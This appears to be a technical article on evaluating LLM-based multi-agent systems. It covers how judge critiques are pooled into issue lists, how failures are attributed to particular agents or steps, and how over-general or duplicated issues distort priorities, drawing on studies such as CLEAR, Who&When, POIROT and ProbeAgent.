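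CLEAR writes between 3 and 15 issues whatever the size of the pool, so an issue on one list can cover far more critiques than an issue on another. Suppose the developer adds a fact-checker that runs only for medical reports, and it has four imperfect critiques. Its list must contain at least three issues, so some of them will probably come from a single critique. The searcher has 300 imperfect critiques and at most 15 issues, so each issue covers at least 20 critiques on average, and more if some critiques contain several complaints. A developer comparing the two lists could mistake a single incident for a pattern. Showing the number of runs next to each issue would prevent that.

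A single run can also fill much of a pool. CUGA made 411 calls on the same 24 tasks with Mistral Medium. Mulian and colleagues excluded one erratic run in which many calls had empty inputs and outputs, which left 336 calls. The excluded run had made the other 75, or 18% of the total. If it had stayed in, complaints about empty outputs might have looked like a frequent problem. Counting runs instead of steps corrects the final figure, but if one run supplies a large share of the summaries that CLEAR reads, there is still less room for problems from the other runs.

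Pool size also matters when comparing models. With Llama 4, CUGA made 939 calls on the 24 tasks, compared with 590 with GPT-4o. Even if both models made mistakes at the same rate per call, Llama 4 would have about 60% more critiques of mistakes.

Averaging scores over nodes causes a related problem. Red Hat (2026) describes how to run CLEAR through EvalHub, a service for evaluating AI systems. This setup scores each node and averages the results. Suppose the planner and the writer score 0.9 and the searcher scores 0.5. The average over nodes is 0.77, but the average over all 1,200 steps is 0.63. Both averages are correct, but adding another high-scoring node would raise the node average even if the searcher stayed the same.

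The Red Hat setup groups steps by their names in the trace, so two components logged under one name would share a pool. Pooling by node also assumes that the same nodes recur from run to run, but some systems create their nodes as they go. *Captain-Agent*, one of the systems that *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) examines, assembles a new team of agents for every task. If one team includes a "tax expert" and another a "finance analyst", each agent's pool may contain critiques from only one run, so it can't show which issues recur across runs. A developer would have to group the agents by role before pooling their critiques.

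Splitting a node's critiques further can make each group more uniform. CLEAR has an optional mode that assesses each tool call separately from the model's reasoning. According to Red Hat, this can show that an agent reasons well but passes badly formed arguments to its tools. The mode takes roughly twice as many model calls.

### What the judge of a single step misses

The writer in run 31 received a perfect score because its input didn't mention Berlin. A judge that reads only one call can't detect what an earlier node left out. A Red Hat script generates eight sample traces, and one of them has a similar gap. The task in that trace is to find the average temperature across all available cities. The research node looks up four cities, and the analysis node correctly gives their average as 17.2°C. But other traces include lookups for London, Sydney and São Paulo, so those cities were available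 too.

The analysis node's input doesn't show this. The research node's recorded input doesn't list the available cities either, so even a judge that read the whole run could only suspect the omission. It becomes obvious only when someone compares several runs. Agentic CLEAR combines critiques from many runs, but each critique comes from a judge that has read only one run, so nobody compares the runs themselves.

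How much a step judge misses depends on how the system passes information along. Some agents send the full history with every call, so the judge sees it too. For other systems, a developer could give the judge everything up to the current step, as the Counsel study did. In a run with 25 calls of equal length, the judge would then read about 13 times as much text as it would if it read each call alone. It still wouldn't see later steps, so a plan may look sensible to it even if the searcher goes on to find nothing.

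This is a particular problem for systems with a central planner. In the two hand-built systems that *Seeing the Whole Elephant* examines, Magentic-One and SWE-Agent, most failures began in the early steps and were closely tied to how the system planned the task and assigned the work. A step judge has the least evidence of what will go wrong at that stage. Later nodes may carry out the bad plan competently, so critiques of those nodes won't mention it.

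Run critiques are meant to fill this gap, but as of September 2026, the EvalHub version that Red Hat describes ran only the step-by-step analysis. A developer using it would get node lists and an average score, but no system list that could show the missing city or a repetitive report.

### Building the system list from the node lists

Another design would skip the run critiques and merge the node lists into a system list. This would combine the seven issues about malformed JSON into one, and the merged issue could name the nodes it affects. The judge would also not have to read long traces.

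Some failures would be missing, though, because no step critique contains them. For example, the planner may write overlapping questions while every node still receives a good score. Similarly, if the system should have called the fact-checker but didn't, there is no fact-checker step to criticise. *MAESTRO* (2026), a set of tests for multi-agent systems, found that failures depended on the path a run took and on how nodes passed on partial results, so it was often misleading to treat them as faults in one component. Many of the failed runs also finished without an error message and gave an answer that looked plausible but was unusable.

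When an issue is merged across components, adding the components' run counts gives the right total only if no run is counted twice. If malformed JSON affects the planner in 10 runs, the searcher in 30 and the writer in 20, the total number of affected runs could be anywhere from 30 to 60.

Mulian and colleagues tried something similar on single runs. One of their tools diagnosed a failed run from the combined results of checks on its steps. Another compared the failed run with a successful run on the same task. The researchers read both diagnoses for 26 pairs of runs and preferred the comparison in 12, with no clear difference in the other 14. In one failed run, the agent had to work out how many days were left on a Spotify subscription. The tool that used step results attributed the failure to the last node not giving a valid answer, while the comparison found a rounding error in the CodeAgent's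 calculation. The comparison tool had a successful run to work from, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of combining step results, but it shows that a diagnosis based on them can be too general to use.

It is also possible to work in the opposite direction, from the system to its nodes. OpenAI and the consultancy Slalom demonstrate this on 992 simulated runs of a system that handles orders for electric cars. They condense each run into a short document, cluster the documents into patterns, and rank the patterns by how common and how severe they are. For a selected pattern, a program starts from a sign of trouble in each sampled run, such as a review that found a problem, and works backwards. It gives each earlier event a score:

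score = 0.4 × proximity + 0.3 × frequency + 0.2 × bridge + 0.1 × role

Proximity is closeness to the sign of trouble, and frequency is how often the event recurs across the sampled runs. The bridge term gives higher scores to events that connect different parts of the run, and the role term gives higher scores to nodes whose job plausibly relates to the problem. The highest scores show which nodes and handoffs to inspect first, but OpenAI stresses that they don't prove a cause.

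This design ties each system-level pattern to particular nodes, which Agentic CLEAR doesn't do. However, the documents include the type of order, and the patterns have names such as pricing drift and wheel or trim mismatches, so the clusters may partly follow the subject of the order. A node fault that contributes a little to many patterns may never rank high in any of them. Events close to the sign of trouble also get the most weight, so a planning mistake at the start of a long run gets less.

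## Tracing a recurring issue to the component that caused it

Someone asks the report-writing system for German heat pump sales since 2025. The planner writes four sensible questions but leaves out the dates. The searcher answers the questions as written and returns pages from 2021. The writer summarises those pages accurately, and the judge criticises the writer because the figures are out of date.

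Agentic CLEAR files each step critique under the node that made the call, so this one goes into the writer's pool. If the same thing happens in 60 runs, "reports stale figures" will probably be near the top of the writer's list. A developer might then instruct the writer to use current figures, but the writer has none, and the instruction could encourage it to invent some.

The judge might also notice the missing dates when it reads the planner's call, since that call's input includes the request. But dates missing from four otherwise good questions are easier to overlook than a 2021 figure in a report about 2025. *Attribution* means naming the node, and sometimes the step, that caused a run to fail.

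### The decisive error

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) made attribution a separate research task. Its dataset, Who&When, contains failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. Human experts marked the responsible agent in each run and the *decisive error*, which is the step whose correction would have made the run succeed.

Xia, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Broke the System?*, write this out formally. Take a failed trace τ, keep everything before step t, replace the action at step t with the ideal one, and let the system continue from there. If R(τ, t) is the resulting trace, then

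K(τ) = {t : R(τ, t) succeeds}

t* = min K(τ)

K(τ) is the set of steps at which correcting that step alone would have made the run succeed. The earliest of these steps, t*, is the decisive error, and the node that acted at t* is blamed for the failure.

In the heat pump run, the planner acts at step 1, the searcher at steps 2 to 5 and the writer at step 6. Adding the dates to the planner's questions would probably have made the run succeed. Correcting one search would not have, because the other three would still have returned old pages, and correcting the writer's call could not have supplied the missing figures. K therefore contains only step 1, and the planner is responsible.

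If the planner had asked only one question, a better search would also have made the run succeed, but the planner would still get the blame because it acted first. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) treats blaming the earliest step as a convention of the benchmark, and *ReCast* (2026) notes that the other steps may contain errors too. A developer could reasonably ignore the convention and repair the searcher, for instance by giving it the original request.

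The definition also doesn't cover runs that fail because of several independent errors. If the planner omits the dates and the writer separately leaves out a table the user asked for, correcting either error alone doesn't fix the run, so K is empty and there is no decisive error. *ASCon* (2026) avoids this by allowing several faulty agents per run. It lists the faulty steps and failure modes of each, which suits an issue list better because each entry already pairs a node with a kind of failure.

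In practice, annotators and judges usually imagine the correction instead of rerunning the system, and the error they blame can depend on the correction they imagine. In one Who&When run, a user wants to know how much money they could make by collecting bottles, using prices from Wikipedia. A recycling expert agent repeatedly fails to find a price, and a validation expert then uses an assumed price. Xia and colleagues identify the assumption as the decisive error. But if a better search would have found the price, the decisive error under the definition is an earlier failed search.

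Actual reruns don't fully settle such cases. Xia and colleagues point out that changing one step also changes the later prompts and tool results, so repeated reruns may point to different steps. Reruns also use a lot of tokens. In their comparison, a method trained on replayed runs used 16.4 million tokens, while a single judge reading each trace once used about 250,000.

### Accuracy on single runs

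The best method Zhang and colleagues tested in 2025 named the right agent in 53.5% of runs and the right step in 14.2%. Some methods did worse than random guessing. The 53.5% is less impressive than it looks because there are few agents to choose from. In a set of 121 Who&When runs used in a later study, 23 have two agents, 89 have three and 9 have four, so picking an agent at random would be right about 36% of the time.

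Agent accuracy is also a looser measure than step accuracy. An agent may act several times in one run, and *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that a method can identify the right agent but the wrong step. For an issue list, identifying the right agent is enough to put the explanation in the right pool, but if the step is wrong, the explanation will probably describe the wrong fault.

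In Xia and colleagues' own method, AgentLocate, a judge names an agent and a step. Three further model calls then re-examine the trace with differently worded prompts, each giving its own answer and a confidence between 0 and 1. The method selects the answer with the highest total confidence. The researchers use these results to train the judge, which then works alone on new runs. The table shows how many test runs each method got right when it read the whole trace at once. The automatically generated systems average about 9 steps per run and the hand-crafted ones about 50.

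| Method and model | Generated: agent | Generated: exact step | Hand-crafted: agent | Hand-crafted: exact step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One judge, Qwen2.5-7B | 13 of 42 | 8 of 42 | 11 of 24 | 1 of 24 |
| One judge, GPT-4o | 22 of 42 | 5 of 42 | 14 of 24 | 2 of 24 |
| AgentLocate, Qwen2.5-7B | 29 of 42 | 16 of 42 | 15 of 24 | 4 of 24 |
| AgentLocate, GPT-4o | 26 of 42 | 13 of 42 | 13 of 24 | 4 of 24 |

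The small Qwen model improved a lot on generated systems, but the number of runs is small and the best result may be partly luck. The model named the right agent in 29 runs when Xia and colleagues used three re-examinations, in 22 when they used five, and in 28 when they used seven.

Long traces remain difficult. Of the twelve hand-crafted test runs longer than 5,200 tokens, AgentLocate with Qwen named the right agent in six and found the exact step in none. Two newer methods rearrange the trace to make this easier. *DCFA* (2026) builds a graph of the dependencies between steps and examines the chains within it. *CoLFA* (2026) uses the handoffs between agents to decide which steps to examine, and groups related work so that a model can compare how each agent processed the information.

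An issue list needs the kind of failure as well as the node, and identifying both correctly is much harder than identifying the node alone. Xia and colleagues tested this on 600 runs with planted errors of 14 kinds. AgentLocate with Qwen named the right agent in 54.8% of the runs, but named both the right agent and the right kind of error in only 10.5%. The models in this test had seven or eight billion parameters, so a current frontier model would probably do better.

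### Asking the nodes

Dellibarda Varela, Sendra-Arranz and colleagues (2026), in *POIROT*, let the agents in a failed run work out who was responsible. The version that worked best has four steps:

1. A separate model reads a description of the system and lists every component that could be at fault, including hardware and people.
2. Each agent reviews the run and writes a report on its own behaviour and that of the others.
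3. Each agent votes privately, without seeing the other reports. It can name one component, several or none.
4. The component with the most votes gets the blame, or the top few if several were at fault.

The researchers compared this with a single judge on Who&When and on two systems in which they planted faults. One system imitates a rehabilitation clinic for children and the other a trading firm with twelve agents. Each cell gives the single judge's accuracy, then that of the private votes:

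| System | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | GPT-OSS 120B | GPT-OSS 20B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When | 30.6%, 55.4% | 40.5%, 47.9% | 36.4%, 49.6% |
| Rehabilitation clinic | 17.3%, 63.3% | 32.0%, 46.7% | 12.7%, 30.7% |
| Trading firm | 53.9%, 85.3% | 33.3%, 83.3% | 40.2%, 66.7% |

The votes did better in all nine cases. The comparison partly favored them, because the tally always lists as many components as were really at fault, while the judge could wrongly report no fault. The votes also used 5 to 23 times as many tokens as the judge on the two systems with planted faults.

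Letting the agents read each other's reports before voting cut accuracy with DeepSeek from 85% to 36% in the trading firm. The firm's data feed included financial results from after the simulated date, an odd but harmless fault. Most reports mentioned it, so many agents added the analyst that used the feed to their votes. They often still voted for the agent that had caused the failure, but the analyst now had at least as many votes.

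A judge that sees the current issue list while attributing a run might favor the most common culprit in the same way. This is only a guess, but having the judge attribute the runs before it sees any list would be an easy precaution.

### Errors that fall on the same node

Wrong attributions harm an issue list less if they are scattered, but there is evidence that they cluster on particular nodes. In Xia and colleagues' tests, the agents that attribution methods most often blamed wrongly tended to do late verification or retrieval, where earlier mistakes first become visible. Some of these agents were also among those most often at fault, so a judge has some reason to suspect them.

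The planted faults give clearer evidence because the researchers knew which components were at fault. In the rehabilitation clinic, an agent called the Diagnosis Doctor acts first. For each of the three models, 60 runs had a fault involving this agent, and the single judge correctly identified the faulty components in only 2, 0 and 1 of those runs. It usually blamed a later component or reported no fault. The full voting procedure, which included discussion between the agents, was correct in 15 of the 60 runs with each model.

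But judges don't always shift the blame to a later agent. In the trading firm, the analyst with the odd data feed works at the start of the process, yet the single judge named this analyst in 42, 68 and 36 of the 85 runs per model in which another agent was at fault. Judges seem to blame whichever agent looks most suspicious, which is often but not always a late one.

### Pooling critiques by the blamed node

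Attribution could feed into aggregation fairly simply. For each failed run, a judge would name the responsible node and explain what it did wrong. The explanation would go into that node's pool, even if the original critique was about a different node, and the aggregator would write the list as before. In the heat pump run, "the planner left out the dates" would go into the planner's pool. The studies above score attributions run by run, so they don't test whether this produces better lists.

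The arithmetic shows what could go wrong. Say the planner caused 60 failures and the judge attributes half of them correctly:

| Where the wrong attributions go | Planner | Searcher | Writer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly to the other nodes | 30 | 15 | 15 |
| All to the writer | 30 | 0 | 30 |

In the first case, the planner's count is too low but still the highest. In the second, the planner and the writer tie at 30, even though the writer caused none of these failures. Accuracy is 50% in both cases, so a developer can't tell from a benchmark score alone which case to expect.

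Other failures can then turn the tie into a wrong ranking. If the writer also caused 20 failures of its own, and the judge attributes all of those correctly, it attributes 50 failures to the writer and 30 to the planner. A developer would start with the writer, although the planner caused three times as many failures.

As with missed failures, someone could correct the counts after reading a sample of runs. If half of the planner's failures in the sample were blamed on the writer, and the writer's own failures were all attributed correctly, the planner's true count is 30 / 0.5 = 60 and the writer's is 50 - 30 = 20. With more nodes, there are more of these shares to estimate, and a small sample gives only rough values.

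Keeping the original label is also useful. A developer who reads "stale figures: visible in the writer's output, attributed to the planner in 30 of 60 runs" can see that the cause is uncertain, which a bare count for the planner would not show.

### Checks between stages

Another approach is to follow a piece of information through the system and see where it disappears. The request contains "since 2025", but the planner's questions don't, so the searcher never received the date and the planner's call is the place to look. This method doesn't require judging what would have happened otherwise.

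The validation tools that Mulian and colleagues ran on CUGA in March 2026 include checks of this kind. One uses text patterns and approximate matching to compare a model call's input with its output, and reports details that the call cut short, changed or invented. Another looks for actions that don't match the model's stated reasoning and rates the mismatch from 0 to 1. Others check whether a node's input contains what its prompt says it should.

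That last comparison can reveal faults between nodes. The prompt for CUGA's API planner requires a summary of the key observations, but in some runs the input lacked it. If the API planner then makes a poor plan, its own critiques will probably describe the plan, even though the repair belongs in whatever was supposed to supply the summary.

Many of the discrepancies these checks find are harmless, and the researchers note that models often recover from small violations. Detection rates for the common problems were between 64% and 88%. Text patterns also need something definite to match, so they can follow "2025" from one call to the next more easily than a request for "recent" figures.

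Comparing a failed run with a successful run of the same task can help to identify which discrepancies matter. In one task, CUGA had to find out whether anyone had answered a question the user had posted about a T-shirt fading in the wash. A tool given only the failed run attributed the failure to the APICodePlannerAgent producing no plan. When Mulian and colleagues compared the failed run with a successful one, they found that an earlier planner had planned to check product reviews instead of replies to the question. The successful run shows roughly what the corrected step would have looked like, so it partly replaces the imagined correction in the definition of a decisive error.

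The 200 requests in the report-writing example are all different, so a developer would first have to get successful runs. Repeating the failed requests, perhaps with a stronger model, would produce some.

### Failures between agents

Attribution assumes that a node is responsible, but some failures arise from how agents respond to each other. For example, agents A, B and C discuss a question and decide by majority vote. A and B start with the wrong answer and C with the right one. After reading the other answers, C switches, and all three vote for the wrong answer.

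Keeping C's answer unchanged would not have fixed the run, because C would have lost the vote two to one unless C had also persuaded another agent. Correcting either A's or B's first answer would have given the right answer a majority. The rule that the earliest step counts therefore assigns the failure to A, only because A's answer comes first in the log. The attribution leaves out the more useful finding, that the group dropped a correct answer without checking it.

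Pitre and colleagues examined 3,211 failed debates. In 1,913 of them (59.6%), they found premature consensus, where agents settle on an answer without independently checking it. In 1,053 (32.8%), the agents treated agreement itself as a reason to agree. These labels overlap with others, and the researchers advise against reading any one label as the single cause of a failure.

They measured the loss of correct minority answers differently, as a share of all debates on six datasets, including those that succeeded. In 13.5% of these debates, at least one agent in the minority started with the right answer and the group still ended with a wrong one. A correct minority prevailed over a wrong majority in only 5.8%. The share of debates that lost a correct minority answer rose with group size, from 11.4% with three agents to 17.7% with seven.

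Pitre and colleagues also compared versions of the debate that differed in only one respect, using the same questions. Going from three agents to seven did not significantly reduce failures, and neither did adding a supervisor or giving the agents explicit roles. Letting the agents retrieve evidence cut the failure rate on two question-answering datasets from 74.6% to 36.4% and also made premature consensus less common. Of these changes, giving the whole group better evidence worked best, and someone looking for a single faulty agent might not have considered it.

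### Where the repair belongs

AdaMAST, the method from Cemri and colleagues that induces a taxonomy from traces, sorts issues by the kind of repair they need. It has three groups, which the researchers call axes:

| Axis | Repair | Example from the report-writing system |
|---|---|---|
| System | Change the orchestration, meaning the program that runs the nodes and passes data between them | Give every node the original request |
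| Role | Change what one node does | Have the planner copy all dates into its questions |
| Domain | Add knowledge about the task | Tell the searcher where official sales figures appear |

The system axis includes failures that don't belong to any node, such as premature consensus. The role axis can be empty. AdaMAST found 13 role issues in a multi-agent system for competitive programming, but none in a simple system where one model solves maths problems and another verifies the answers.

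The boundaries between axes are not always clear. In one experiment, issues that AdaMAST identified guided a program that redesigned a system for solving olympiad problems. One role issue was that the coordinator combined conflicting answers badly. The program responded by changing verification from a pass-or-fail test to a bonus in an answer's score. That is arguably a repair to the orchestration, although the issue was on the role axis.

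There is little evidence that the three groups themselves help. Cemri and colleagues compared the full taxonomy with a flat list of issues. The taxonomy scored 3.3 percentage points higher on one benchmark and 1.7 points higher on another, but neither difference was statistically conclusive.

No study seems to have directly tested whether "where does the repair belong?" is easier to answer than "who caused the failure?". A clear advantage of the repair question is that it can have more than one right answer. Any of the repairs in the table might prevent some stale figures, whereas the definition of a decisive error allows only one culprit per run. The repair question can also be answered with evidence from many runs, so misdiagnosing one run matters less.

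But choosing a repair still requires some idea of the cause. If the search tool ignores date filters, copying the dates into the planner's questions won't help much.

The question about repairs is easier to answer, though. A developer can give every node the original request, rerun the 200 tasks and count the stale reports. If they fall from 60 to 8, the repair works, even if nobody agrees on which node was to blame. Checking the attributions would mean correcting a different step in each of the 60 failed runs and continuing every run from there. The planner might still be dropping other details from its questions, so the developer should also check whether reports about the wrong country or product have become less common.

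## Issues that are too general or say the same thing twice

Counting the reports that rely on old pages before and after a repair works only if the list has exactly one issue specific to them. If the list has only a broad entry such as "poor source quality", the count also includes reports that rely on press releases or on a single page, so a successful date filter may barely change it. If three entries all describe old pages, no single entry's count shows how common the problem is.

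An issue is *over-general* when it covers failures that need different repairs. *Duplication* means one failure appears under several issues on the same list. Overlap between two lists can be deliberate and, unlike duplication within one list, can help connect a symptom with a likely cause. Yehudai and colleagues use it this way in Agentic CLEAR, where CUGA's unfinished tasks appear on both the system list and one node's list.

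### Why fixing one problem causes the other

Splitting issues leaves fewer that are too general but makes it more likely that two entries describe the same failure. Merging has the opposite effect. A method could in principle merge only the right entries, but an issue's wording often doesn't show which repair it needs.

Suppose a program merges any two issues whose similarity is above a threshold, and the searcher's list contains these invented pairs:

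| Pair | Similarity | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| "Returns outdated market data" and "Cites superseded standards" | 0.52 | The same (a date filter) |
| "Returns outdated market data" and "Takes market data from press releases" | 0.66 | Different (a date filter, a block on certain sites) |

A threshold of 0.50 merges both pairs and creates an over-general issue, while 0.70 merges neither and leaves a duplicate. A threshold of 0.60 merges only the pair that should stay separate, because both issues in that pair mention market data. A language model that reads the issues can group them more accurately than a fixed threshold, but it still has to infer the repair from a short sentence.

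### Overlapping issues in CLEAR's output

CLEAR's results for Mixtral 8x7B on TechQA, the set of technical support questions, show both problems. When the judge was given a general prompt, the two most common issues were "Omission of necessary details or steps" (36.3% of responses) and "Lack of specificity and completeness in responses" (31.2%). An answer that omits a necessary step is incomplete, so a critique that matches one of these issues would probably match the other too.

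The shares of responses with each of the two issues add up to 67.5%, but Yehudai and colleagues report that 48.1% of responses had any issue at all. At least 19.4% of responses therefore have both issues, which is 62% of those with the less common one. The share with at least one of the two is between 36.3% and 48.1%.

Both entries are also too general. A developer could not tell from either one whether to retrieve more documents, ask the model to write out every step, or raise a limit on answer length.

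When the judge had specific criteria, the list contained a single issue of this kind, "Lacks completeness and omits crucial details", at 59.6%. The duplicate was gone, but one entry now covered nearly three quarters of the responses that had any issue. (The higher figure doesn't come from merging alone, since the judge's prompt had changed too.)

Duplicate issues also make it harder to compare models. With the general prompt, the list for another model, Phi-4, has one entry for missing completeness and details, at 10.9%. Comparing that with Mixtral's 36.3% or 31.2% would understate the difference if many of Mixtral's responses had only one of the two issues. It would be better to compare it with the share of Mixtral's responses that had either issue.

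### Three aggregators compared

Yehudai and colleagues ran three aggregators on critiques of Mixtral's answers: IBM's implementation of key point analysis, and CLEAR's language-model version with either GPT-4o or Llama 3.3 70B. Their published lists allow a rough check for duplication. Adding up the shares of all the issues and dividing by the share of responses with any issue gives the average number of issues per flagged response:

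| Aggregator | Maths: issues listed | Maths: issues per flagged response | Support: issues listed | Support: issues per flagged response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key point analysis | 11 | 4.6 | 11 | 4.6 |
| GPT-4o | 9 | 1.6 | 8 | 2.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 6 | 2.1 | 13 | 3.8 |

The aggregators worked on the same model's answers to the same questions, so most of the difference between their numbers probably comes from how much each aggregator's issues overlap and how loosely it matches critiques to issues. A high number can also mean that responses really had several problems.

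Key point analysis did worst because it takes its issues from individual critiques. Its list for the maths problems has separate entries for incomplete steps (5.4%) and missing steps (3.9%). The list also includes "The error leads to an incorrect final answer", which covers 82% of the flagged responses and would fit almost any failure in maths.

The same list contains "The calculation in step 7 is incorrect", which names one step but probably matched errors at many others. The support list has a similar entry about missing details of "the vulnerability", which was matched to 55.1% of responses, though probably no more than half of the questions were about a vulnerability. An issue with specific wording can therefore still be broad, and a developer has to open some of the matched examples to find out whether it is.

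The two language models wrote more general issues. Yehudai and colleagues preferred GPT-4o's and noted that Llama's could be redundant. Llama's support list, for example, has separate entries for not addressing the user's question (43.3%) and lack of relevance to the question (19.4%). Llama also wrote six broad issues for maths but thirteen for support, so choosing an aggregator doesn't determine how broad its issues will be.

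This comparison is a matter of reading the lists. Nobody labelled which issues were duplicates or checked which ones needed several repairs.

### How much a broad category can hide

ProbeAgent offers a way to measure over-generalisation. Huang and colleagues sorted the same 961 agent failures twice, once into eight fixed categories and once with their own grouping method, which compares causes. The 264 failures in the largest fixed category, "incomplete" (27.5% of the total), fell into 163 of the method's groups. Those in "instruction violation" fell into 107 groups, and those in "verification failure" into 102.

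The full collection of 1,244 failures shows what such a category can hide. These three groups would all count as unfinished work, though the repairs in the last column are only suggestions:

| What the agent does | Failures | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|
| Transfers a customer to a human and omits the required closing actions | 8 | List the closing actions in the transfer instructions |
| Keeps planning a call it needs to make and never makes it | 5 | End the run's planning stage after a set number of steps |
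| Keeps researching and never creates the JSON file it has to deliver | 4 | Reserve some steps for writing the file |

A developer who saw only "incomplete, 27.5%" might tell the agent to finish its work. That instruction is unlikely to help if the agent treats the transfer as completing the job.

Although the fixed category is clearly too broad, the 163 induced groups are probably too narrow, because one repair might fix more than one of them. For example, a general limit on preparation might fix both the endless planning and the endless research. The research group's description also mentions JSON files, even though Huang and colleagues argue elsewhere in the paper that a missing CSV file and a missing JSON file can be the same failure.

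### Groups of one or two

An issue is supposed to recur, so a group that contains a single failure doesn't yet qualify. How many groups do qualify depends heavily on the margin μ in ProbeAgent's group-level condition:

| Failures analysed | Margin μ | Groups | Groups with more than one failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,244 | 0.02 | 565 | 204 |
| 1,244 | 0.05 | 659 | About 165 |
| 961 | 0.05 | 505 | 124 |
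| 961 | 0.20 | 665 | 38 |

At a margin of 0.20, 94% of the groups contain only one failure, so the result is closer to a list of incidents than a list of issues.

The method's main accuracy measure doesn't help much with choosing a margin. Agreement on withheld failures was 88.5% with a margin of 0.02 and 89.3% with 0.05, although the lists differed by almost a hundred groups. Huang and colleagues chose 0.02 because it produced more groups with several failures, and because more groups included failures from more than one agent configuration (a model combined with the program that runs it), 27 compared with 13.

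Some of the fragmentation may come from the data, since the failures span 22 configurations and many kinds of task, from customer service to spreadsheets. A developer who runs one system 200 times would probably see failures repeat more often.

A group of two similar failures also needs checking. ProbeAgent ran each test task three times during its search, so both failures could come from the same task. In that case, they would show that the agent repeats a mistake on that task, but not that it makes the mistake on other tasks. Counting the distinct tasks in each group, as well as the failures, would reveal this.

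An agent may still repeat a failure that was seen only once. Huang and colleagues tested this by building new tasks that kept the suspected trigger but changed details such as the subject or the file format. Of 94 explanations tested on at least three new tasks, 20 recurred in at least two thirds of the tasks, 26 recurred in a smaller share and 48 never recurred. Because the new tasks were designed to provoke the failure, these rates don't show how often it would happen in ordinary use, but they do show that group size alone is a poor guide to whether a failure can recur. Most single failures were never tested this way, since 404 of the 565 groups had no such tests linked to them.

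### How duplication changes priorities

Suppose outdated pages affect 60 of 200 runs of the report-writing system, and press releases used as evidence affect 30. The list has three entries for outdated pages, and the matching step assigns each critique to only one issue:

| Issue | Runs | Share of runs | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses press releases as evidence | 30 | 15% | 1 |
| Returns pages from earlier years | 20 | 10% | 2 (tied) |
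| Ignores the date in the request | 20 | 10% | 2 (tied) |
| Cites superseded documents | 20 | 10% | 2 (tied) |

A developer working from the top of the list would start with press releases, although outdated pages affect twice as many runs. If the list shows only issues above 12%, it leaves out outdated pages.

The effect is different when a critique can match several issues, as in CLEAR. Critiques of outdated pages might match all three entries, giving each a count of up to 60. The problem would keep its high rank but take up the top three places, displacing two other issues from a list of ten.

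A developer who merges the entries afterwards should count distinct runs, as when merging issues from several nodes.

An over-general issue, by contrast, ranks higher than it should. If "poor source quality" combined the 60 runs with outdated pages and the 30 with press releases, it would cover up to 90 runs, or 45%, and might top the list. A developer would expect a large gain from fixing it, but a date filter would leave a third of those failures in place.

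You can't tell from the counts whether a list of issues is split correctly. Three issues at 10% each might be one failure described three times, or three failures that each need their own fix. If they are separate failures, it is right to rank them below the 15% issue.

### Describing an issue by contrast

One remedy for over-general descriptions is to show the language model similar cases that don't have the issue when it writes them. For each large cluster, *ProbeLLM* selects a few typical failures near the centre and a few failures at the edge, then pairs each edge failure with the most similar test case that the tested model got right. The language model writes a description from the typical failures and the pairs.

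Suppose the searcher fails on a request for "current rules on drones" but succeeds on "rules on drones in force in 2026". A model that sees only the failures might write "returns outdated sources". A model that sees both results might write the narrower "returns outdated sources when the request implies a date without stating one". The narrower description also suggests having the planner add the date as a repair.

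This approach needs runs that are known to have succeeded, so a developer using CLEAR would have to bring back some of the runs with perfect scores and check them for failures the judge missed.

ProbeAgent checks its descriptions using other failures as the near misses. This helps separate two issues that might otherwise overlap, whereas comparing with successes helps show when a failure occurs.

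Neither kind of contrast corrects a bad grouping. If the same failure is in two groups, ProbeAgent still requires a description that fits one group and excludes the other, so the language model may rely on an unimportant difference, such as the file format. This could be why the description of the research failures mentions JSON, but the published examples aren't enough to tell.

Five annotators gave *ProbeLLM*'s descriptions an average of 4.37 out of 5 for specificity. The reported ratings don't include descriptions written without the contrasting cases, so they can't show how much the contrast contributed.

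Huang and colleagues ran a stricter check on ProbeAgent. Two annotators read 30 failures, each with the description of its own group and the description of a similar group, without knowing which was which. One annotator accepted 28 of the correct descriptions and the other accepted 26. Both rejected 25 of the 30 incorrect descriptions, and either accepted or couldn't decide on each of the other five. In some of those cases, the two groups may describe the same failure.

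### Merging passes

Most language-model methods include a step that merges overlapping issues. The best record of what such steps do comes from Cemri and colleagues, who counted the issues at each stage for 203 AdaMAST lists. Merging reduced the total from 5,379 issues to 4,498, or by 16.4%, and the median list length from 24 issues to 20.

Removing duplicates across AdaMAST's three groups of issues (system, role and domain) cut the number of issues by 5.6%. A check of names and placement cut the remainder by 4.1%, and a final review of overlaps and gaps cut it by another 7.6%. These figures probably understate how much AdaMAST merges, because it also consolidates issues within each group before the count starts.

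One list of issues shrank by 65.7%, while another grew by 25% because the final review can add issues for failures that the draft missed.

The audit counts issues but doesn't test whether the merges were right. A list that shrinks from 24 issues to 20 might have lost duplicates or useful distinctions. Someone could sample the merged pairs, read a few failures from each issue, and judge whether one repair would fix both. A similar sample of pairs that stayed separate would show how many duplicates remain.

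Names alone don't show whether two issues are the same. In ProbeAgent's data, the labels "inconsistent-timing-artifact" and "invalid-timing-artifact" can describe the same failure, so Huang and colleagues don't use matching labels to decide whether a failure has recurred.

### Hierarchies

A hierarchy of issues avoids having to choose a single level of detail. The list has a few broad headings, and each one opens to show narrower issues. A developer could see that source problems affect 45% of runs, then open that heading to find separate counts for old pages and press releases.

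One general category can cover several different issues. TRAIL is a benchmark of agent traces that four software engineers annotated with 20 categories of error. Cemri and colleagues matched AdaMAST's 29 issues for these traces to the closest TRAIL categories, and six of them fell under "Incorrect Problem Identification". One of the six was confusing two entities, another was using the wrong point in time, and a third was filtering a table incorrectly. These probably need different repairs.

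Broad headings are also easier to apply consistently. When a panel of four language models labelled 117 TRAIL traces, its agreement with the engineers (Cohen's kappa) was 0.725 for broad areas of failure but only about 0.34 for the 20 categories. Part of the gap comes from translating AdaMAST's issues into TRAIL's categories, because the two sets don't match exactly. Even so, a count for a broad area is likely to be more reliable than the counts for the narrow issues within it.

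There is little evidence that a hierarchy makes a list more useful, since the gain from AdaMAST's three groups over a flat list was small and inconclusive. A hierarchy can also hide duplicates by placing them under different headings, where nobody compares them.

### Checking which issues occur together

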